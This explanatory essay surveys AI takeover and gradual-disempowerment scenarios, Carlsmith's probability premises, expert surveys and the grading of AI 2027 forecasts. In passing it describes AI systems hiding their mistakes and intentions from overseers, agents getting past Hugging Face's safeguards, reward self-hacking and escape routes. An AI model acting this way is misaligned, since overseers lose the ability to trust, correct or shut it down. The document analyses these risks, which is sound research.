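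In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity. He expects either few deaths or almost total extinction, partly because people who saw their planet becoming uninhabitable would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 percent.

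Levin also points out that today's AI systems often behave irrationally when they defy people, so an AI that took over might not work out what it would lose by sparing anyone. His argument about resistance is strongest if people could see the danger and still act. If they had already handed control of their armies to AI, it might be able to ignore them.

If an AI took over but kept people alive, they would still have lost control of their future, possibly forever. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight preference for keeping people alive might house them in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the biosphere. Preserving Earth would take more of the AI's resources, though he thinks probably still less than a billionth.

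### Losing control for good while everyone lives

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites three forms of disempowerment from a 2024 paper by Bales. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). All three could in principle be temporary.

To win back control, people would need some leverage, such as work that others depend on or the ability to cut off the electricity. They would also need to understand the AI systems well enough to know what to change, and to have other institutions that could take over the work. A country that still has one of these can use it to rebuild the others. For instance, a government that controls the power supply but no longer understands its AI systems can insist on simpler ones. If all three are gone, it is hard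 to see how a recovery would start. In the absolute version of disempowerment, people may also be too poor or too closely policed to try.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding lost human skills would take so much money for so long that no institution could justify it when AI already does the work better. Suppose a city's water system needs 200 trained operators, and only ten people still know the job. If each of them can train two others a year, and the trainees can then teach as well, the city could have its 200 operators in about three years. But if it waits until all ten have died, it will have to train new operators from manuals.

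Past this threshold, recovery is unattractive but may still be possible, and governments do very expensive things in wars and emergencies. For the loss to be permanent, something would also have to keep them from ever making the effort, such as AI systems that resist or rivals that would overpower any country that slowed down.

The AI might also stop working. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which the AI running a fully automated world switches itself off, perhaps because it has found a way to give itself unlimited rewards. People could not understand or operate the machines that kept them alive, and they might have to return to primitive technology amid violent conflict. Whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on how much they could recover.

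The best evidence that disempowerment is reversible would be people reversing some of it. A city might take a decision back from its AI, keep the service running with people or a different system, and stick with the change even though the AI advised against it. A formal right of appeal is weaker evidence, because an appeals office can hear 10,000 complaints a year and change nothing. *Policy myopia* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up ways to object, uses them to show that it listens, and then hands more decisions to AI.

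Evidence that the loss is permanent is harder to get, because even a very long delay doesn't rule out recovery. It would be a bad sign if determined governments had tried several times to regain control and failed, particularly if AI systems had blocked them. But by the time anyone could be sure, it would be too late to act on it.

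## What does each kind of story have to assume?

The stories differ greatly in what it would take for humans to lose control. The table compares six of them. Some entries are judgments, because few of the writers fill in every detail.

| | Single AI (Bostrom, Sable) | *AI 2027*, race ending | Measurable targets (Christiano) | Production Web (Critch) | Collapse in a crisis (Christiano) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) |
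|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of capability gain | Days to months | About a year | Years | Years | Years | Years to decades |
| One AI or many | One | One, later allied with a rival | Many | Many | Many | Many |
| Source of misalignment | Drives that nobody intended | Training that rewards success more than honesty | Targets close to what people want | Targets that cover only output | AI that learns to seek influence | None needed in any single AI |
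| Ability needed to take over | Very high | High, but people supply the weapons and factories | Almost none | Moderate | Moderate, because society is already weak | None |
| Competitive pressure needed | Little after release | Strong, mainly between two countries | Fairly strong | Very strong | Strong | Strong and lasting |
| Visible warnings | Few or none | One serious warning | Small faults that people patch | Many | Some open attempts to seize resources | Shrinking influence, but no disaster |
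| Point of no return | When the AI far surpasses people | About two and a half years before the killing | No clear date | When people can no longer shut the factories | During the crisis | No clear date |
| Endpoint | Usually extinction | Nearly everyone dies | People live without control | Extinction | Lasting loss of control, perhaps extinction | Loss of influence, with extinction only after further steps |

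Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario would need its own column. It doesn't require an AI to take over, but it does require most of society's backups to fail together.

### Great ability or years of neglect

Two researchers compared seven takeover stories in 2021 and found that the fast and slow ones require different assumptions. In a fast story, the AI improves so quickly that nobody can stop it after its release. People may have to make only one or two bad decisions, such as building the AI and releasing it. But the AI starts in a very weak position and has to beat everyone else, so it needs enormous ability, probably in hacking and persuasion.

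In a slow story, people hand power to AI systems over several years. The systems may need only enough ability to keep what they already have, and they can use the factories and drones that people built for them. But companies and governments have to keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often after seeing some of them misbehave, so a slow story needs a convincing account of why nobody stops.

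It is hard to say how much ability a fast takeover would require. On an economic view, an actor would need a large share of the world's output or computing power before it could overpower the world, and a newly escaped AI wouldn't have that. Adolf Hitler's rise suggests that an actor can start with much less. He controlled almost nothing in 1920 and much of Europe about twenty years later. But he did so by persuading millions of people to follow him, so his example is better evidence about an AI that can win supporters than about one that has to fight alone.

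The slow stories have to assume that people would keep deploying AI systems that looked dangerous. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when it might have brought a temporary advantage. But countries kept burning fossil fuels long after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. Nuclear war would bring immediate and obvious harm to whoever started it, while the harm from fossil fuels comes decades after the profit and falls mostly on other people.

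AI could resemble either. If an automated factory poisons a city, the cause is fairly clear and the owner may end up in court. If a ministry gradually forgets how to work without AI, the harm may not be felt until much later. Competitive pressure is therefore a more plausible explanation for gradual disempowerment than for the Production Web, in which people carry on despite years of obvious trouble.

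A story is also less believable if it depends on particular people making a long series of mistakes, as in *AI 2027*, than if it ends the same way no matter who takes each step, as in the Production Web.

Jedlička points out that the gradual stories also assume AI keeps improving without interruption. A long war, a chip shortage or a political revolt could interrupt that progress. Gradual stories are more exposed to such interruptions because they take longer, but Vredenburgh argues that accumulating risks could keep growing even if progress halted.

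Changing one assumption can also produce a new story. Suppose armies give command to AIs that faithfully serve their own countries but misjudge what a rival's AI will do. The AIs might commit in advance to wars that neither country wants and that their commanders can't call off. This story assumes strong military competition and a fault that each army misses when testing its own system.

### Fixes that work for a while

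The same two researchers use "hackability" to mean how far people can align AI by fixing each fault as it appears. In a fast story, hackability hardly matters because there is no time for a second attempt. In Critch's flash economy, the faults might be easy to fix, but automated companies spread across the world within months.

In a slow story, it matters a great deal how long a correction lasts, and the most dangerous corrections are those that last for years and then fail. For example, a hospital's AI might hide its mistakes. If one correction makes this AI and all its successors honest, the hospital has solved the problem. If every correction fails within a week, the hospital stops using the AI and other hospitals hear about it. A correction that works for five years is worse, because during that time the hospital dismisses the people who used to keep the records and gives the AI more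 to do. Then a more capable version hides its mistakes in a way nobody can detect.

A slow catastrophe requires fixes that work well enough to build confidence but eventually fail. The researchers thought AI development was probably heading toward such fixes unless somebody found better methods, because the most workable approach they knew of was to train AI to look good to human judges, as in Christiano's 2021 story.

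Low hackability is safer only if people respond to the failures, and they might not. Sotala warned that a bad enough accident could weaken the institutions that would have to contain the next AI.

### How long can people keep making the same mistake?

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much a slow story depends on the loss of control going unreversed. Suppose society has a 20 percent chance each year of permanently taking back control from AI systems. The chance that it fails to do so within ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If the yearly chance is only 5 percent, the chance of failure over ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent.

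The longer a catastrophe takes to unfold, the more time people have to reverse course. If the chance of reversal is 20 percent a year, a takeover that needs six months has an 89 percent chance of finishing first, while a gradual loss of control that needs thirty years has about a 1 in 800 chance. If the chance of reversal is 5 percent a year, the thirty-year process still has only a 21 percent chance. Anyone who thinks gradual loss of control is likely must therefore think that reversal is quite unlikely in any given year.

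The yearly chance of reversal probably wouldn't stay constant. A frightening accident could raise it, and growing dependence on AI would lower it. If it started at 20 percent and halved every two years, the chance of no reversal in ten years would be about 43 percent. Most reversals would then happen in the first four years, which is a reason to worry about losing the early opportunities that Duvenaud describes. The model also treats society as a single actor, whereas one country might reverse course and then fall behind its rivals.

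### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to put a number on an argument about AI takeover. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 people would lose control to AI systems that seek power because of problems with their goals, and that this would cause an existential catastrophe. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He did not assume a sudden jump in ability or a single dominant AI.

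| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that surpasses the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
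| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

Recent events have largely confirmed the first two premises. Companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the incentives are no longer in doubt. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got past its safeguards. The estimate of 65 percent by 2070 now looks far too low, though one can still argue that no AI yet beats the best humans at, say, political strategy. If both premises are certain, the overall probability is the product of the other four, or about 10 percent.

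That isn't a full update, because premises 3 to 6 are still open and their probabilities should change too. Carlsmith thought aligning powerful AI would be difficult, but noted that fifty years was a long time to make progress. If the AI arrives in the 2020s, researchers will have had only a few of those years. He also gave premise 4 a fairly large chance of being false because he expected a good number of warning shots first. Some warnings have come, but they have caused far less than $1 trillion in damage, which is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost.

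Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of his friends and colleagues already found the subject alarming.

Another researcher can accept the structure of the argument and reach a very different estimate. Carlsmith assigned 65, 35 and 20 percent to the three premises of a shorter version, which again multiply to about 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned them around 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that people have more time than he expects.

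Soares's view was much closer to the fast stories. He thinks that intelligence is the main obstacle to building world-changing technology such as microscopic machines, and that an AI that gets 90 percent of the way to a working design doesn't get 90 percent of the power. Carlsmith replied that the first airplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and that airplanes then improved over many years. If dangerous abilities improve the same way, people get a chance to respond to the early versions. Carlsmith suspected that questions like this one explained much of the gap between the two estimates.

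### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky describes a common error, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a writer breaks an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them until the event looks very unlikely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of doing this in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gave a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that nobody shuts the AIs down after a near miss, and 80 percent that they can then defeat humanity. Multiplied together, these give a 2.6 percent chance that all five happen.

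Part of the problem is that people don't revise their beliefs enough at each step in the chain. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than the blogger expects, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods then have a 60 percent chance of failing, and that the chance of no shutdown is 70 percent because the AIs hide their intentions well. The total rises from 2.6 percent to about 9 percent.

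Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because each figure was already conditional on the earlier safeguards failing, and added that people also make the opposite mistake when they accept a detailed story without multiplying the chances of its parts. That is a fair reply. Harms shows how easily the same method can support the opposite conclusion. A 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence each year sounds generous, but over a hundred years it gives humanity a 63 percent chance of not surviving.

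A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same end. Harms lists gradual disempowerment, dangers nobody has thought of, and deliberate misuse, to which the blogger had separately given 8 percent. Carlsmith likewise called his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because someone might build such a system without any strong incentive, for example out of scientific curiosity. He would have added only a percentage point or two for cases like that. His estimate did not include people using AI to seize power, or harm from misaligned AI that doesn't seek power, so it leaves out a good part of the gradual stories.

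The way someone divides up the problem can also decide who has to do the explaining. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
- The AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

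Any one of these is enough to save humanity, so the catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working after the previous ones have failed, the risk is about 6 percent. To get it below 1 percent, each would need about a 69 percent chance. An optimist therefore has to defend a specific account of how people survive, rather than just call the disaster speculative.

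But the calculation still multiplies probabilities, and the safeguards are not independent. A government too disorganized to enforce a ban may also be too disorganized to inspect AI systems. The result also depends on what counts as survival. Cappelen and colleagues count it as a catastrophe if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives, but not if AI merely gains political control. A comfortable version of gradual disempowerment would therefore count as survival in their calculation but as a catastrophe in many others.

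### Does adding routes make it look too large?

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares instead lists things that he thinks must all go right to avoid ruin. For example, governments must not obstruct efforts to prevent it, researchers must notice every lethal problem in time, and companies must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Because any one failure could be fatal, he put the chance of ruin above 90 percent.

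A long list of things that must go right can exaggerate the risk, just as a long list of premises can understate it. Suppose three things must go right and each has a 50 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three go right is 12.5 percent. But suppose they all depend on how competent society is. Each has a 90 percent chance in a competent world and a 10 percent chance in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three go right rises to about 37 percent.

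Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated and that survival is more likely than the product of their probabilities suggests. He remains pessimistic because he thinks society is incompetent, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. Commenters raised a more basic objection, that he had not listed the premise that an early rogue AI would win. Rob Bensinger, who edited the essay, defended this assumption by pointing to how quickly programs overtook people at Go. But Go is a game with fixed rules, whereas an AI trying to take over would have to deal with factories, soldiers and other AIs.

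Adding up the probabilities of different stories can also overstate the total risk. Stories can share premises, such as superintelligence, and can exclude one another. If an AI seizes power in 2030, people can't gradually lose control in the 2040s. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a sudden takeover and, if that doesn't happen, a 40 percent chance of a gradual loss of control. The total is 58 percent, not 70. A forecaster who estimates each story's probability without accounting for what has already happened will count some futures twice.

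Both methods work if the probabilities are conditional and the routes are separate. In practice, it is worth trying both, because the results can show that someone's estimates are inconsistent. For example, a person might get 3 percent by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster, and 60 percent by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to survival.

### Slow dependence and sudden takeover

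The two kinds of story can also be stages of a single one, in which gradual loss of control makes a sudden takeover easier. Suppose an AI would need to control 60 percent of a country's weapons, networks and factories to overpower that country. If people have given AI systems 5 percent in the first year, an AI would have to seize another 55. If people have given them 50 percent ten years later, it would have to seize only 10, even if it is no more capable than before. If people hand over everything, no takeover is necessary.

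Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a catastrophe can also speed up disempowerment, just as dependence on AI weakens a society's protection against catastrophe. After a pandemic, for example, a short-staffed government might give AI systems emergency powers and never revoke them. A forecaster who treats the sudden and gradual risks as unrelated would miss this.

How to reduce the risk depends on which assumptions are true. If one AI could take over within weeks of its release, nearly all the protection has to come before release, from secure laboratories, reliable tests and a willingness not to build the system at all. Waiting for a warning before acting would be close to useless. If the loss of control takes years, people can also act after release. They can keep staff who know how to do the work without AI, pay for backup systems that don't share a supplier, and agree with rivals on limits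 that would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage if it adopted them alone.

Limiting dependence on AI helps prevent both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control, because a country that can run its power grid and army without AI is harder to take over quickly and can more easily reverse its decisions about AI later. But limiting dependence is less convenient, and it can also leave people with less warning. If companies keep their strongest AI inside the laboratory while improving it, society becomes less dependent, but people also see fewer of the small failures that might have warned them.

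Measures aimed at one route may do little about another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that limits on what AI may do by itself still leave people free to misuse it. Requiring a human to approve every important decision does little if that person has only thirty seconds to decide, no relevant knowledge or no real authority to refuse. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using accidents to build support for a ban, creating conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with people, or investing in monitoring, depending on which of the four survival stories seems most likely.

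### How experts divide the risk

In August 2020, researchers asked 135 people at AI safety and governance organizations to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say which scenario was most likely to have been responsible. Seventy-five replied, and the results came out in 2021. The average answers were:

| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligence quickly takes over | 16% |
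| AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically together | 16% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people lose influence | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

Respondents disagreed a lot despite the even spread. Each scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one person, while almost everyone gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. Most were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (complete certainty). Sixty-nine percent said they had become less worried about the single superintelligence since entering the field, though some may only have come to think that another disaster would happen first.

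That survey predates ChatGPT, *AI 2027* and the paper on gradual disempowerment, and its respondents worked on AI risk professionally. Later surveys cover more people but don't divide existential risk in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The question didn't separate respondents who feared a war with robots from those who feared that humans would live comfortably but lose control of their future.

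*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did ask about separate dangers. Its 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Most of the gradual stories begin with overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth out of 24 as a worry but only twentieth for severity. This is only weak evidence against those stories, because most of them take longer than five years and the question wasn't about existential catastrophe.

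One AI expert surveyed in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that slowly accumulate. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes Field's results as showing two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low odds of disaster, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high odds. Gradual disempowerment fits neither camp well, because it could happen even if every AI were a controllable tool.

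Governments' advisers don't have a better breakdown. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "loss of control" both for people passively giving control away and for AI systems actively undermining it. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists detailed threat modeling and estimates of uncertainty among the main things still missing.

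### What the disagreement is about

People might disagree about existential risk because they have different facts, expect different things to happen, or value different futures. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and early 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

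They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, pair by pair, to find the disagreements that didn't follow from any other. About 40 percent of these were about cause and effect and 26 percent were about forecasts, both well above the shares expected from the guests' mix of premises. Another 19 percent were about current facts, about half the expected share, and only 11 percent were about values.

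For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure. These disagreements roughly match the table's rows on the speed of capability gain and the point of no return.

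The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold their beliefs. The pessimists in the study also talked mostly about superintelligence escaping control, and values would probably matter more in a debate about gradual disempowerment. In the same study, Koçak and colleagues found signs that values mattered more in arguments about AI companions. Those arguments were often about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of them to be sure.

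## How have writers made their scenarios specific enough to check?

Forecasts can settle some of these disagreements, but only if they are specific enough to turn out wrong. *AI 2027* predicts that the leading AI company's revenue will reach a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025, which anyone can check, unlike a claim that AI will transform the economy. Other writers test their ideas by getting people to act out a crisis, or by describing step by step how a policy would work.

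### A history of the future from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes AI's development year by year up to 2026. He had meant to continue until AI could do everything people can, but lost his nerve. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that someone who missed the date could mistake the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Kokotajlo foresaw AI that reasons step by step before answering, American limits on chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million. He also expected AI-written propaganda to be a serious problem by now, but one of the *AI 2027* team, quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts, admitted that it "hasn't been as effective as feared".

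Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. People also remember the 2021 post because it held up, which is a selection effect. If a hundred people each had a 3 percent chance of writing an impressive forecast by luck, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one would do so. But very few people were writing forecasts this detailed in 2021, so luck seems unlikely to explain all of the post's accuracy.

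### Grading *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team didn't think any good scenario had tried to follow events all the way through. They wrote theirs one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They said their goal was predictive accuracy.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario has leading AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after its publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at publication, reached that value by October, after six months, which is a pace of about a third.

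| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| Leading US company's head start on its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

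The 65 percent figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each category first to keep computing power from dominating the result. Averaging all fifteen directly gives 75 percent, and the median is 84. Their choice is reasonable, but the test isn't very precise if the same results can give either 65 or 84 percent.

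Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centers, rather than what AI can do in the real world. The plot depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and by the team's own estimate this was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. Part of the gap was there from the start, since the team now thinks it overestimated the speedup in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of that year is close to its original assumption for the beginning. One of the writers replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's projections, which is at least evidence that customers find AI useful.

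Most of the predictions without numbers did well. As predicted, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, few people used them as personal assistants, and programmers adopted them quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of these predictions were easy, and that one long passage about how companies train AI was already true when they published it. They also found a possible miss in the scenario's prediction that, unless users provoked it, AI would no longer behave as outrageously as Bing's Sydney had. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked and partly on its own.

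*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, gave a more favorable result, finding reality only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. But the scenario was then less than six months old. Covering five months of it in six is 83 percent of the predicted pace, and at that pace the delay would grow to about five and a half months by the end of 2027.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies actually earned. A scenario that gets benchmark scores right can therefore easily get revenue wrong, and vice versa.

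### The model behind the dates

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model of when AI would outperform the best human coders. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code and equations in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and concluded that it was "pretty bad".

The main complaint is about how the model projects the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. It starts at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In one version, to which the modelers gave about 40 percent of the weight, each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then

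4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

AI would therefore be able to do tasks of any length within four years, however capable it was at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The modelers had also treated the 10 percent as certain, although the result depends heavily on it.

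METR's data had only 11 points at the time, too few to tell one accelerating curve from another. To illustrate this, titotal fitted two curves that matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other tasks of a few months.

Some complaints were about presentation. A graph that the team shared widely as the scenario's prediction hadn't come from the model. The documentation also described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices and agreed to make this clear. He also accepted that the graph didn't represent the model, and he removed an argument for faster growth that actually supported slower growth. He still disagreed with titotal about the method in general. The team defended publishing even a flawed model because it lets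 others see and criticize the reasoning, as titotal had done.

The graph also caused a problem when the team graded its own predictions. The length of coding tasks AI could do had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace the model itself gave for a 2027 scenario.

In December 2025 the team replaced the model. With Lifland's estimates, the accelerating version of the old one gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

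- Two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the fact that improvements get harder to find, and it also had a bug.
- One year came from new estimates, including slower growth in the length of tasks AI could do.
- One year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.

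The team said that fixing the model had changed their views more than any event in the world had. This supports titotal's view that the original model was unsound, though not every part of the critique. The new model still assumes that doublings get easier, and many of its inputs are still guesses.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

The team has publicly revised its dates several times since then. The table gives two members' median dates. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher comes later and makes the company's human researchers unnecessary too.

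| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Faster progress in coding was the main reason for the April revision in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

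In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 65 percent, because the team had dropped some expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The update also reported a clear miss, since in the scenario China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, and nothing like this seems to have happened. The worst numerical error was in predicting how many people would call AI an important issue, because the survey the team had chosen showed no change.

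The August update also introduced a simpler way to forecast an automated coder, using how much AI speeds up programmers today. If the part of the speedup above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(speedup needed − 1) / (speedup today − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the amount by which this speedup exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. Getting there would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But the result is very sensitive to today's speedup, which is hard to measure. A METR study had found a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, the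 same formula gives the spring of 2030.

Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On this measure, reality would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their own model, updated less than three months earlier, had put the chance of this below 4 percent even with Kokotajlo's estimates, which were the most aggressive. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

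This relies too heavily on one report. METR estimated the acceleration at between 1.3 and 3, and Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind AI's share of it. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent likely, and that people should have made much of this update months earlier. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest slower progress.

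If the November forecast is right, the model that titotal criticized will have given a better date than its more careful replacement, but only by luck, because it ignores where AI starts. Three large revisions within a year are better evidence of how uncertain these dates are than any single forecast. The forecasts have also become harder to check. Since August they have been based on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can, so if governments impose a slowdown, nobody will find out whether the dates were right.

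### Acting it out

Someone writing a scenario alone decides what every character does, so a president can overlook an obvious move to suit the plot. In a tabletop exercise, a different person plays each character. The AI Futures Project runs one with roles such as the American president, China's leader, the head of an AI company, and the AIs. Players decide what their characters do, and the organizers work out the consequences. Exercises like this informed *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo explain that because all the players pursue their own goals, the story is less likely to depend on somebody ignoring their own interests.

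Intelligence Rising is an older game of the same type. Teams represent governments and AI companies and choose policies and research projects over several rounds. Facilitators decide which succeed, partly by rolling dice. In 2024, after 43 games over four years, the facilitators reported that racing between teams tended to make the world unstable. Teams often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and poor computer security could change the outcome.

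The 43 games are more like repeated runs of one model than 43 observations of how a crisis might go, because the designers decide how fast AI improves and how hard it is to align. If the organizers tell a player that the AI secretly wants power, and it then takes over, we learn only what might follow from that assumption. Players also aren't heads of state, and they have a few hours, nothing to lose, and often a professional interest in AI risk. Still, a single game can be useful if a player finds a move that a plan's writers never considered.

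### Writing out a policy

Turner and Kokotajlo use "scenario scrutiny" to mean testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether anyone in the story has missed an action that would obviously benefit them.

They apply this to the idea that America should beat China to artificial general intelligence. They quote the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks what the government would do with a one-year lead. It could attack China's AI projects, try to buy China off, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. A plan that ends with winning the race doesn't include this decision.

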